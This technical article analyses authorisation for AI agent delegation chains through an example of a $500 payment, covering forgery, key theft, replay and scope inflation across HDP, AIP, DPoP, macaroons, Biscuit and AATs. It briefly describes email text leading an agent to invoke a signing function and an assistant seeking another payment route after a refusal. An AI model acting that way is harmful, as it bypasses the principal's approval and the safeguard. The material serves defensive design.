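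If the issuer signs each hop, the key stays in one place, but every agent has to reach the issuer before it can delegate. Dalugoda presents offline verification as a strength of HDP, because a verifier needs only the public key, the session identifier and the time. Verification would still work offline, but an agent with no network connection could not add a hop. Dalugoda contrasts HDP with OAuth's token exchange, which needs a reachable server, but HDP with issuer-signed hops also needs one whenever an agent delegates.

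The issuer would also need rules about what to sign. At a minimum, it should authenticate the requesting agent and refuse to sign a hop in another agent's name.

AIP avoids this choice by giving each agent its own key. An orchestrating agent creates a new key pair for each short-lived sub-agent, which signs only its own blocks. The table compares what an intruder could forge under each arrangement.

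| Arrangement | After a break-in at the sub-agent | After a break-in at the payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| One HMAC key for everyone who checks tokens | Any approval from Ana | Any approval from Ana |
| HDP 0.1, agents hold the issuer's key | Any approval and any hop | Nothing |
| HDP 0.1, issuer signs each hop | False hops, if the issuer signs whatever it receives | Nothing |
| AIP, each agent has its own key | Blocks in the sub-agent's name | Nothing |

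"Nothing" applies only to forgery, since an intruder in the payment tool can simply skip the check.

### Stolen keys and slow rotation

An attacker who has the issuer's real key can forge credentials even if the verifier makes no mistakes. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case NIST cites in which foreign actors used a stolen commercial signing key to make tokens for government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

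Attacks like this led to NIST's token guidelines, IR 8587. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) was published as a draft in December 2025, and NIST released the final version on 15 September 2026. The guidelines are for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and under the draft, conformance is voluntary unless another policy or contract requires it. They mainly cover tokens with public-key signatures, so they apply to a system like Ana's but are less useful to a broker that uses HMACs. According to Pogorelec, the final version covers protecting signing keys, limiting what each key can do, and verifying tokens properly before granting access.

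Designers are most likely to overlook limiting each key's use. The draft recommends such limits, along with an explicit audience and scope in every token, to reduce the damage from a stolen key. Ana's server could sign payment tokens with one key and mailbox tokens with another, and the payment tool would trust only the first. The draft also bases a key's working life on how people use it, such as whether it serves more than one customer.

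Short-lived tokens don't help against a thief who has the server's key, because the thief sets the expiry time and can make another token when the first expires. Ana's 10:05 limit does protect her from someone who copied only her token.

Once a key is stolen, every verifier has to stop trusting it, and both HDP and AIP handle this poorly. In HDP, the issuer starts signing with a new key, and verifiers keep the old one until all tokens signed with it have expired, which takes up to 24 hours by default. This suits a planned key change but not a theft, because the thief can forge a token that expires next year. Verifiers have to drop the stolen key at once, which also invalidates every genuine token signed with it. A verifier that works offline will keep accepting the key until someone updates it by hand.

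An AIP identity document lists an agent's keys and gives each a validity period. In Prakash's sample document that period is three months, so someone who stole a key might be able to use it for that long unless the operator published a new document and verifiers fetched it. An agent whose identifier is its key can't change keys without becoming a different agent. Identity documents may point to a list of revoked keys, but neither of AIP's reference implementations enforces a check of that list, and Prakash leaves full revocation to version 2.

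Established products have gaps too. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared the draft with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and found that automatic rotation of signing keys was still in the project's backlog in January.

A token made with a stolen key has a valid signature, so the payment tool can't detect the forgery by inspecting the token. To make detection possible, the authorisation server could keep a hash, a short fingerprint, of every token it issues. Each night the tool could send back the hashes of the tokens it accepted, and any hash missing from the server's records would indicate a forgery. Checking with the server before each payment would block forged tokens before any money moved, but would add one network call. That seems worthwhile for a $500 transfer, provided the thief hasn't also gained control of the server's records.

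An issuer may also sign something it shouldn't. The doctored invoice misleads Ana into doing this, but an attacker might bypass her. In HDP's typical set-up, the person issues the token through a software kit at the start of a session. If the kit runs on the same machine as an agent that can execute commands, text in an email might lead the agent to call the signing function itself. HDP allows a credential proving that a human was involved, but both the credential and the check on it are optional.

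Such a token counts as misuse of a valid credential under the test in Ana's matrix, because the issuer made it. The defence still belongs at the issuer. The server should show Ana the payment on a page it controls, and no agent should be able to reach the signing function.

### If the signature scheme weakens

HDP 0.1 and AIP both rely on Ed25519 alone. AIP has no *post-quantum* option (one designed to withstand quantum computers), and Prakash defers support for multiple algorithms to a later version. An attacker can't trick a verifier that supports only one algorithm by mislabelling a credential's algorithm, but replacing that algorithm means changing the protocol and every program that uses it.

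That drawback looks more serious since 2 December 2026. *Feds*, a report by Matishak and Martin (2026) for the news site The Record, describes a joint statement by three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre declined to name the algorithms. The US government hasn't named them either, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises it for this.

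Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The NSA's advisory tells operators to look for the algorithms on a list that includes EdDSA, the family to which Ed25519 belongs. The list alone is weak evidence because, as Matishak and Martin point out, the guidance doesn't call these algorithms broken, and none of them was approved for national security systems anyway.

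A footnote in the advisory further supports Valsorda's reading. It allows 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems, even though that is also below the approved size, while the passages Valsorda quotes make no such exception for Ed25519. A reviewer should treat Ed25519 as suspect and ask how quickly a design could replace it.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December to separate research by the AI company Anthropic on post-quantum cryptography. NIST remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urges organisations to adopt them faster, starting with high-risk systems. Quantum computers were already a reason to adopt them. R Street, a Washington think tank, cites a March 2026 estimate by Google researchers that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography could take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

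An attacker who learned to compute an Ed25519 private key from the public one could sign new tokens for as long as any verifier trusted an Ed25519 key. Ana's old token would still be useless for payment, because it expired at 10:05. Valsorda argues that authentication in general becomes secure only when no vulnerable key is still trusted. If the attack took a lot of resources, attackers would probably target long-lived issuer keys first, since one success would give access to every principal's payments. A sub-agent's key that works for ten minutes would hardly be worth the effort.

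Signatures on audit records have to stay convincing for as long as the records are kept. Ana's accountant might keep an HDP token for seven years to show that she approved the payment. Once anyone can compute the issuer's private key, anyone can write an approval dated December 2026 with a signature that looks as good as the real one. Ana could also claim that her real approval was forged. Switching new tokens to another algorithm doesn't protect the old records.

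Whoever keeps the records has to act before the attack becomes practical. They could hash each day's records and sign the hash and date with a post-quantum scheme, so that a record forged later would be missing from the signed set. They also need the full tokens, because removing the principal's details from a copy, as HDP allows for privacy, invalidates the root signature.

US policy sets dates for the change. In *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House tells agencies to include access-control systems that use vulnerable public-key algorithms, as well as systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. Matishak and Martin give 2031 as the deadline for digital signatures in the most important systems.

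Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones, which is a problem mainly for long delegation chains. Slides by Regenscheid (2026) list a signature under ML-DSA-44, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, at 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Ana's JWT would grow by about 3 kilobytes, which is manageable. An HDP token with ten hops has eleven signatures, which would take up about 35 kilobytes as text, more than the 8-kilobyte limit Prakash gives for a web request's header. HDP can send a short reference to a stored copy instead, but the verifier then needs a network connection to fetch it.

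A design can prepare for the change without trusting the label in a token. NIST (2025) defines *crypto agility* as the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. If each protocol version permits exactly one algorithm, the payment tool can accept both versions during the move and then refuse the old one. Its operator has to set a date to stop accepting the old version, because an attacker who can forge the old signatures will keep using it for as long as it works.

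Ana's forgery row might now read:

| Attack | Mitigation | Evidence for the mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Prevents: the tool accepts one algorithm per token version and only keys it already holds for Ana's server, and checks the signature over the exact bytes received. Detects: each night the server compares the tokens the tool accepted with those it issued. | A proof for the signature scheme, which assumes a secret key and a hard mathematical problem. No tests yet of the tool's own code. | Anyone with the signing key can forge any payment until the tool drops that key. The server's operator keeps it in a hardware module; the tool's operator must be able to remove it within an hour. A break in the signature scheme would affect every key that uses it, so removing one key would not be enough. |

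## Replay: using a genuine credential or approval again

Replayed tokens have valid signatures, so the checks that stop forgery don't stop replay. Ana could lose money to it in three ways. A thief might copy the sub-agent's token from a log and use it. The sub-agent might present the same token twice. Or the bank's reply might get lost, and the assistant might then get a fresh token on the strength of the same approval and pay again. A defence against one of these often does nothing about the others:

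| Defence | A thief uses a stolen token | An agent presents a used token again | An agent gets a fresh token for a used approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Limits the time | Limits the time | No effect |
| Audience restriction | Stops use at other services | No effect | No effect |
| Session binding | Stops use in other sessions | No effect within the session | No effect within the session |
| Single-use identifier | Stops the thief only if the agent gets there first | Stops it | No effect |
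| Sender constraint | Stops a thief who can't use the key | No effect | No effect |
| Record of used approvals | Limits the thief to one payment | Stops it | Stops it |

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Its customers had given it OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. Investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant found that thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The thieves then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake, so one stolen token could lead to several more credentials.

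Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. On 28 August the investigators reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave no access to other accounts at the same companies, because nobody had connected those accounts to Drift.

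The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The tokens all came from one vendor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to the vendor's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained why it stored them there.

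CYFIRMA's *The Trust Cascade* (2026) points out that multi-factor login didn't stop the thieves, because the tokens already carried trusted access. It also argues that each victim's logs showed Drift behaving as usual, so only a comparison across customers would have revealed the theft. That second claim seems too strong, because Larsen and colleagues list suspicious client names and addresses on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and tell customers to search their own logs for them.

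Ana is exposed in the same way if the maker of her assistant keeps thousands of users' tokens in one database. Audience restriction would not have helped Drift's customers, because the intruders used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. Sender constraint would have helped only if the intruders had been unable to reach or use the private keys.

### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a token lasts for a time T and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment of its life. A token stolen at age t has T − t left, and the average over all values of t is:

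(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2

The chance that a stolen token has at least time d left before it expires is 1 − d/T. The table uses three minutes for d because the internet company Cloudflare found that the Drift thieves took about that long to copy one of its databases, according to CYFIRMA.

| Token lifetime | Average time left | Chance of at least 3 minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (HDP's default) | 12 hours | 99.8% |
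| 1 hour (upper end of AIP's recommendation) | 30 minutes | 95% |
| 5 minutes (Ana's token) | 2.5 minutes | 40% |

A payment takes about a second, so a thief with a script would succeed with nearly every live five-minute token. Short lifetimes help more with stored copies. If a server issues tokens at a steady rate and a log keeps them for 30 days, about 1 in 30 of the logged tokens is still live when each lasts 24 hours, compared with 1 in 8,640 when each lasts five minutes.

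The calculation doesn't apply to an intruder who watches tokens as the server issues them, because that intruder always gets the full lifetime. It also leaves out *refresh tokens*, which a client swaps for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A five-minute access token gives little protection if the thief can keep renewing it with a refresh token. According to CYFIRMA, the Drift thieves had both kinds.

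The IETF's 2025 security advice for OAuth says that when a program can't authenticate itself to the authorisation server, the server must either bind the program's refresh token to a key or replace the token at every use. If the server replaces tokens, and a thief and the real client both try to use the same one, whichever tries second presents an invalidated token, which alerts the server.

### Where a stolen token works

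Any service that receives a token could try it somewhere else. If Ana's sub-agent called a dishonest tool by mistake, that tool could forward her token to the real payment tool. Audience restriction stops this when the token was issued for the dishonest tool, provided the payment tool checks the audience on every request. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, report that audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many deployments, and they recommend sender constraint as the more robust defence.

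HDP binds each token to a session, so a token from yesterday's session won't work today. Dalugoda acknowledges that a stolen token still works within its original session, and advises token lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. The binding does little for an assistant that keeps one session open all day, and it doesn't stop an intruder who controls one of Ana's agents, because that intruder is already in the session.

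The binding also fails if the payment tool takes the session identifier from the incoming request, because a thief can read the correct identifier in the stolen token and copy it into the request.

### DPoP, step by step

DPoP ties a token to a private key. The agent sends a second small JWT, called a *proof*, with each request. For Ana's payment it would work like this:

1. The sub-agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
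2. It signs a proof for the token request. The proof contains the public key, which the authorisation server uses to check the signature.
3. The server issues the token with a hash of the public key in an extra field, `cnf`.
4. The sub-agent signs a new proof for its call to the payment tool and sends it along with the token.
5. The tool checks the token and the proof, and pays only if both pass.

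Without its signature, the proof in step 4 contains a header and a set of claims:

```json
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..." }
}
{
  "jti": "proof-19c2e8",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "payment-tool/pay",
  "iat": 1796637720,
  "ath": "hash-of-the-token",
  "nonce": "value-from-the-tool"
}
```

The `jwk` field holds the public key. The claims contain the proof's identifier, the request's method and address, the time (10:02), a hash of Ana's token (`ath`) and, if the tool asked for one, a nonce. Fett and colleagues list twelve checks. Some concern form, such as whether the request carries only one proof and whether the proof uses a public-key algorithm. The tool also verifies the signature, compares the method and address with the actual request, and rejects a proof that is too old. It then confirms that the token's hash matches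 `ath` and that the public key matches the hash in `cnf`.

A proof, unlike a token, can safely include the key used to verify it, because the tool compares that key with a hash that the authorisation server signed.

Delegation complicates this because the server binds each token to the key that signed the proof, and in Ana's system the assistant requests the sub-agent's token. If the assistant signs the proof, the sub-agent can't use the token. The sub-agent therefore has to either sign the proof and give it to the assistant to attach to the request, or make the request itself.

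A thief who copies only the token can now no longer use it. One who can run code on the sub-agent's machine still can, even if the private key never leaves a hardware module. The thief can have the module sign new proofs while the machine is online, or sign proofs with future dates to use elsewhere. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs proofs in advance to evade the bank's audit controls. A *nonce*, an unpredictable value that the tool sends and the next proof must include, prevents signing in advance because nobody can sign a value before seeing it. DPoP allows several proofs to include the same nonce, so the tool has to store each proof's identifier to stop the proof from being reused. A thief who steals the identity with which the machine obtains its tokens can bypass sender constraint.

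The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount and payee, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect them. If someone altered the body of Ana's request, the payment would still fail because her token fixes the amount and account. If the token had a broad scope like `payments:write` instead, the altered payment would go through.

A tool whose developers never added DPoP will probably ignore the `cnf` field and accept the token from anyone, which reviewers may miss. They can check quickly by sending the tool a bound token with no proof.

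DPoP does not prevent Ana's double payment, because the sub-agent has the key and can sign a second valid proof for the same token. Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof for every retry.

### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) uses this to bind a token to the client's certificate. The authorisation server puts a hash of the certificate in the token. The payment tool hashes the certificate on the incoming connection and responds with a 401 if the two hashes differ. The tool only needs to confirm that the same key holder is connecting, so it doesn't need to check who issued the certificate.

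The connection protects the whole request, including the body, and there is no separate proof for a thief to copy. But replacing a certificate invalidates every token tied to the old one. Many services also end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, which then has to pass the certificate's details to the tool. Campbell and colleagues leave the method of passing them to the operator. An attacker who can bypass the load balancer can forge these details if the tool accepts them without checking where they came from.

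The IETF recommends either method. Mutual TLS suits Ana's sub-agent if one company runs the sub-agent and the tool and controls the network between them. DPoP is easier for software that runs on Ana's computer or connects to another company's systems.

### Presenting the same token twice

HDP's verifier runs seven checks, but none tests whether the token has been used before. The verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time. A payment changes none of these, so a token that passes once will pass again until it expires.

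AIP has the same gap. Prakash acknowledges it and points to encrypted connections and nonces as the main defence. AIP's replay test used tokens that had expired a minute earlier. The verifier rejected all 100, but the test covered only expiry and did not check whether a live token could be replayed.

Ana's payment tool stores the identifiers it has used, which works for one tool with one database. But if the tool runs as two copies that can't communicate, the sub-agent can send the same token to each. Neither copy can distinguish it from an unused token, so any rule that accepts unused tokens will accept this one twice. Fett and colleagues note the same problem with DPoP's proof identifiers when several servers behind one address share no state.

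Fully offline verification therefore cannot enforce single use unless each token works at only one copy. A designer could do this by naming one copy in the audience field, but the payment would then fail whenever that copy is down. For most payment systems, a shared database is simpler.

The tool has to look up the identifier and record it in one indivisible operation, or it could accept two simultaneous requests that use the same identifier. It can delete an identifier once the token has expired, so short token lifetimes keep its list of identifiers small. At 100 payments a second, five-minute tokens need a list of 30,000 identifiers and 24-hour tokens need 8.64 million.

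The developers must also decide when to record the identifier. If the tool pays first and crashes before recording it, the sub-agent can pay again with the same token. If the tool records the identifier first and then crashes, the token can't be used again and nobody knows whether Northside Paper got its money. The assistant will probably ask for a new token.

### One approval, several tokens

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 transfer whose acknowledgement gets lost. An issuer that tracks only the first token creates a second, and the money goes out twice even though each token was used only once.

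They call this *semantic replay*, which they define as issuing, admitting or carrying out an authorisation beyond its budget. An authorisation here has three parts:

- σ, the action: the principal, the operation with all its arguments, and the resource it affects
- e, the event in which the user confirmed that action
- b, the budget, meaning how many times the action may happen

A system resists semantic replay if three counts never exceed the limit b for any authorisation: the uses it makes available, the uses it admits for execution, and the effects in the outside world. For Ana's payment, b is 1. The definition doesn't depend on a token identifier, so a new token, a new session or a different sub-agent doesn't create a new right to pay.

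Xu and colleagues tested how often agents request an action again when they are unsure whether it worked. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, and created the uncertainty in four different ways. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent requested an equivalent action again in 4,036 of them, or 39.8%.

| What went wrong | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
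|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The overall rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to one developer's models. But these rates apply only after something has gone wrong. If one payment in a thousand lost its acknowledgement, a 58% rate would produce about six repeat requests in 10,000 payments. Asking again is reasonable when the payment may have failed. The fault lies with the issuer, which granted a new token every time when ordinary single-use tokens were used.

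### Issue, Prepare, Commit

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a lasting record of each authorisation, separate from any token. In Ana's case it would work as follows:

1. **Issue.** When Ana approves the payment, the authorisation server records the action, her confirmation, the budget of one and an expiry time. The database allows only one record for each pairing of action and confirmation, so a later request gets the existing record back.
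2. **Prepare.** Before contacting the bank, the payment tool changes the record's status from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible operation. If two copies of the tool try at once, only one succeeds. The system also computes a fixed key for this payment by hashing the record's identifier, the number of the use and the name of the tool.
3. **Commit.** The tool sends the payment to the bank with that key. The bank returns a receipt containing the same key, and the tool changes the status to "committed".

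If the tool crashes after preparing the payment, it uses the same record to send the payment again with the same key. The bank recognises the key and returns the earlier receipt without moving more money. A service that treats repeated requests with the same key as a single request is called *idempotent*.

The status in the record also determines what happens if Ana changes her mind at 10:02. If it is still "issued", she can revoke the approval and no token will work. Once it is "prepared", the payment may already be at the bank. An approval with a larger budget needs further rules for dividing the budget among sub-agents.

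### The tests

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other controls on 282 scripted workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are earlier systems that check whether an agent may take an action. SUDP issues a single-use grant for one exact operation. The table gives the share of attempts that got through.

| System | Unauthorised first action | Parameters changed after approval | Fresh token for a used approval | Same token or grant used twice |
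|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of use only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

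The earlier systems have rows of 100% because, by design, none of them keeps a lasting record of which approvals an agent has used. SUDP's row is the most instructive for a reviewer because SUDP passes every test that most people would associate with "replay" and still pays twice.

Xu and colleagues built Server Ledger, a plain database, to compare with CapLease. It keeps the same records and follows the same three steps, but it sends the agent only a reference to the record, while CapLease sends an authenticated copy. The two did equally well throughout, and they conclude that the protection comes from the stored state. Ana's system can therefore keep its JWTs and add a database table. By the same reasoning, anyone who proposes a new token format to prevent replay should have to explain where the record of use is kept.

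Other tests tried to make the record fail. In 12,000 runs, the testers killed and restarted the software at one of twelve points, and no duplicate payment or message resulted as long as the receiving service was idempotent. In 28,200 races between revoking an approval and using it, no revoked approval went through. The three steps added 0.92 milliseconds on average, far less than a language model takes to answer. These results are good evidence for the design, but the tests used the designers' own code and simulated services, and a real bank may behave differently.

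### What the record depends on

The key prevents duplicate payments only if the bank checks it. When Xu and colleagues ran the system with a service that ignored the key, a crash between the payment and the receipt led to duplicates. The record can limit how many payments the tool starts, but it doesn't show whether the bank carried out a payment that got no reply. If Ana's bank doesn't support such keys, the tool should look up the payment's status before trying again, and ask a person if the status is unclear.

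The software also has to recognise when two requests mean the same thing. An agent might write "$500" and later "USD 500.00", which a simple comparison would treat as different actions. Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects. Tool-specific matching rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated requests with different effects as equivalent.

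The largest failures came from wrong information in sources the system trusts. With correct tool descriptions and records of where data came from, none of 9,584 security cases led to an unsafe action. Unsafe actions occurred in 97.1% of cases when the testers marked tools that change things as read-only, in 94.1% when they labelled outside content as coming from the user, and in only 1.5% when they left out the organisation's policy.

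Signing the descriptions solves only part of this problem. In a separate test on 27 high-risk tools, an attacker could downgrade every tool to a harmless category when the descriptions were unsigned, and signed descriptions stopped all 27 attempts. But a signature doesn't correct a mistake by the person who wrote the description. If the developer marks the payment tool as read-only, the system won't require an approval for Ana's payment.

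### Ana's second $500

Suppose the bank's reply to Ana's payment gets lost and the assistant retries with a second token. That token is live, has the right audience and comes with a valid DPoP proof, so a payment tool that records only token identifiers pays another $500.

The smallest fix is to give Ana's approval its own identifier, have the authorisation server copy it into every token it issues for that approval, and have the payment tool record both that identifier and the token's. This is enough if the payment tool is the only route to the bank. If the assistant could use a second payment tool with its own database, each tool would pay once, so the record would have to be kept at the authorisation server or somewhere else that both tools check.

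The tool should answer the second request by returning the original receipt, or at least by reporting that this approval has already led to a payment. A bare refusal could lead Ana's assistant to look for another way to pay. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks under attack. The agents safely completed 9% of the tasks when the system only refused a request, 37% when it gave structured feedback, and 55% when the agent also used the reason for the refusal to replan.

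If the assistant shows Ana the approval page again after the timeout and she clicks a second time, the server may record a new confirmation with a new budget, in which case the record would not prevent a second payment. Xu and colleagues require a repeated request for the same confirmation to keep its original identifier. The page should also tell her that an earlier payment may have gone through. If she owes Northside Paper another $500 next month, that payment needs a new approval.

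Restoring the database from an old backup can also mark used approvals as unused. Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can roll the record back. Ana's operator can come close to meeting that assumption by voiding every approval that was open at the time of the backup or issued since.

Her replay row now has evidence and a longer list of conditions:

| Attack | Mitigation | Evidence for the mitigation | Residual risk |
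|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Prevents: the token lasts five minutes and works only at the payment tool and with the sub-agent's key. A shared record allows one payment per approval, and every retry reaches the bank with the same key. Detects: the tool logs repeat requests as they arrive; Ana sees a second $500 on her statement, perhaps days later. | Xu and colleagues found no duplicates in 282 workflows and 12,000 forced crashes, using an idempotent service. No tests yet of Ana's own system or bank. | An intruder on the sub-agent's machine can use its key and make the payment early, though only once. Ana can approve twice. Assumes that the bank honours the key (the tool's operator must confirm this), that the tool's description is correct (its developer), and that nobody restores an old copy of the record (the server's operator). |

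## Scope inflation: gaining authority after issuance

Ana approved one payment of $500 to one account. Her agents could still end up with more authority than that, even if every token is genuine and the payment tool accepts each one only once. There are five ways for this to happen:

| Route | Example in Ana's payment | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a signed scope | Someone changes 500.00 to 5000.00 in the token | The signature |
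| Removing a restriction | The sub-agent strips out a limit that the assistant added | A format that doesn't let the recipient recover the wider token |
| Widening on delegation | The assistant writes the sub-agent a token for any payee | A check of each token against its parent |
| Obtaining a broader token | The sub-agent exchanges its token for a wider one, or asks Ana to approve more | The authorisation server's rules, and Ana's attention |
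| Adding up narrow grants | Three sub-agents each spend the whole allowance | A running total |

Editing a signed scope counts as forgery in Ana's matrix. The other four can succeed with valid signatures throughout.

### The subset rule

Most defences rest on one rule: an agent can pass on only authority that it has. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a draft submitted to the IETF, expresses this using C(T), the set of tool calls that a token T permits. A call includes the tool's name and all its arguments. For every token derived from another:

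C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

If every hand-over obeys the rule, the last token in the chain can't permit a call that the first one didn't. A child token must also expire no later than its parent.

Suppose the assistant's token lets it initiate a payment of exactly $500 to Northside Paper's account, look up the payment's status and cancel it, all until 10:05. The assistant might try to give the sub-agent any of these tokens:

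| Proposed token for the sub-agent | Does it obey the rule? |
|---|---|
| Initiate the same payment, until 10:05 | Yes |
| Everything the assistant can do | Yes, because equal authority is allowed |
| Initiate a payment of up to $500 to the same account | No, because the parent doesn't permit a payment of $300 |
| Initiate a $500 payment to any account | No |
| Initiate the same payment, until 10:15 | No, because it outlives its parent |

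Ana never approved the $300 payment on a $500 invoice in the third row, though it may look harmless because it costs her less. To let the assistant take a discount, she has to include "up to $500" in her original approval.

Software can't list every permitted call, so it compares the restrictions in the parent and child tokens. Under Niyikiza's rules, an exact value may replace a range that contains it, and a list of allowed values may only get shorter. A check that loops over the child's restrictions and compares each with the parent's can easily miss an omitted one. For example, it would pass a child that doesn't restrict the account number, even if the parent does. Niyikiza prevents this by requiring the child to restrict exactly the same arguments as its parent, if the parent restricts any.

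Some restrictions are hard to compare. The March version of the draft allowed regular expressions, which are patterns that text must match. It gave no general method for deciding whether one pattern permits only what another does, so Niyikiza had verifiers accept a child's expression only if it was identical to the parent's. This is safe, but it rejects some tokens that are narrower.

### Macaroons

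Changing a signed JWT requires the issuer's key, so an agent cannot narrow its own token. To save time, an assistant may pass its whole token to a sub-agent, which can then cancel payments as well as make them. Several formats avoid this by letting the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

A macaroon does it with a chain of HMACs. Let K be the authorisation server's secret key. The server starts with an identifier and adds Ana's two restrictions:

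```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "approval-81")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "account = 000123456")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "amount = 500 USD")
```

The assistant receives the identifier, the two restrictions and t2, but not K, t0 or t1. To narrow the macaroon for the sub-agent, it uses t2 as the key for one more step:

```
t3 = HMAC(t2, "action = initiate")
```

It then passes on the identifier, all three restrictions and t3, but not t2. The payment tool has K, so it can recompute the chain from the start and compare the result with t3. If they match, it checks the request against every restriction.

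A sub-agent that wants to cancel payments would have to drop the last restriction, which requires t2. It can't compute t2 from t3, because recovering an HMAC's key from its output isn't feasible. It could add a restriction, such as "amount = 5000 USD", but the amount would then have to equal both 500 and 5,000, so the macaroon would permit nothing. If R is the set of calls that satisfy a new restriction, then C(child) = C(parent) ∩ R, which is always a subset of C(parent), so the tool never has to compare a child with its parent.

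Macaroons have the same forgery weakness as any HMAC token because the tool needs K. The protection against removing restrictions also depends on the assistant keeping t2 private. If t2 appears in a log that the sub-agent can read, the sub-agent can use the wider macaroon.

### Biscuit

Biscuit is a token format that does the same job with public-key signatures. Each block of restrictions comes with a new public key, and the matching private key signs the next block. With lower-case p for private keys and capital P for public ones, Ana's token would look like this:

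```
s0 = Sign(server's private key, block 0 + P1)
s1 = Sign(p1,                   block 1 + P2)
```

Block 0 holds Ana's approval. The assistant receives it with a signature, s0, a public key, P1, and the matching private key, p1. To narrow the token, the assistant generates a new key pair, P2 and p2, writes "initiate only" in block 1, and signs that block and P2 with p1. It passes both blocks, both signatures and p2 to the sub-agent, but not p1. The tool starts from the server's public key, follows the signatures to P2, and checks that the token contains the matching private key. If the sub-agent removed block 1, it would have to supply p1, which it never received.

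Both formats protect restrictions by withholding the previous step's secret. The important difference is that a Biscuit verifier needs only a public key, so it can't forge tokens.

Biscuit can also express more complicated conditions, in a logic language called Datalog. AIP uses Biscuit for its delegation chains, and Prakash gives this rule for a 50-cent ceiling:

```
check if budget($b), $b <= 50;
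```

Datalog rules add complexity because every verifier has to run an engine to evaluate them. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft, gives this as one reason to build delegation from the existing JWT standards instead. AIP makes the rules easier for most users by generating them from four fixed templates, so a developer supplies only the tools, budget, depth and expiry time. Its most permissive profile still allows full Datalog, capped at 1,000 evaluation steps.

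### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens (AATs) keep the JWT format and bind each token to its holder's key. The root token specifies the assistant's public key. To delegate, the assistant writes a child token that specifies the sub-agent's key, includes a hash of the parent, and signs it. The sub-agent sends the payment tool the whole chain and a signed proof for that call.

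The tool then checks six things:

1. The key named in each parent signed its child.
2. The depth rises by one at each step and stays within the limit set at the root.
3. No child outlives its parent.
4. Each child permits a subset of what its parent permits.
5. Each child contains the hash of its own parent.
6. The party making the call has the last token's key.

The fifth check covers a case that the others miss. Suppose the assistant holds one approval for December's paper and another for January's, both for $500 to the same account. A child approval made under December's would also fit under January's. The sub-agent could swap the parent to make a used approval look unused, and get paid twice. The hash prevents this by tying the child to December's approval.

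The proof in the sixth check covers the tool's name and every argument, so it also protects the amount and payee, which a DPoP proof does not.

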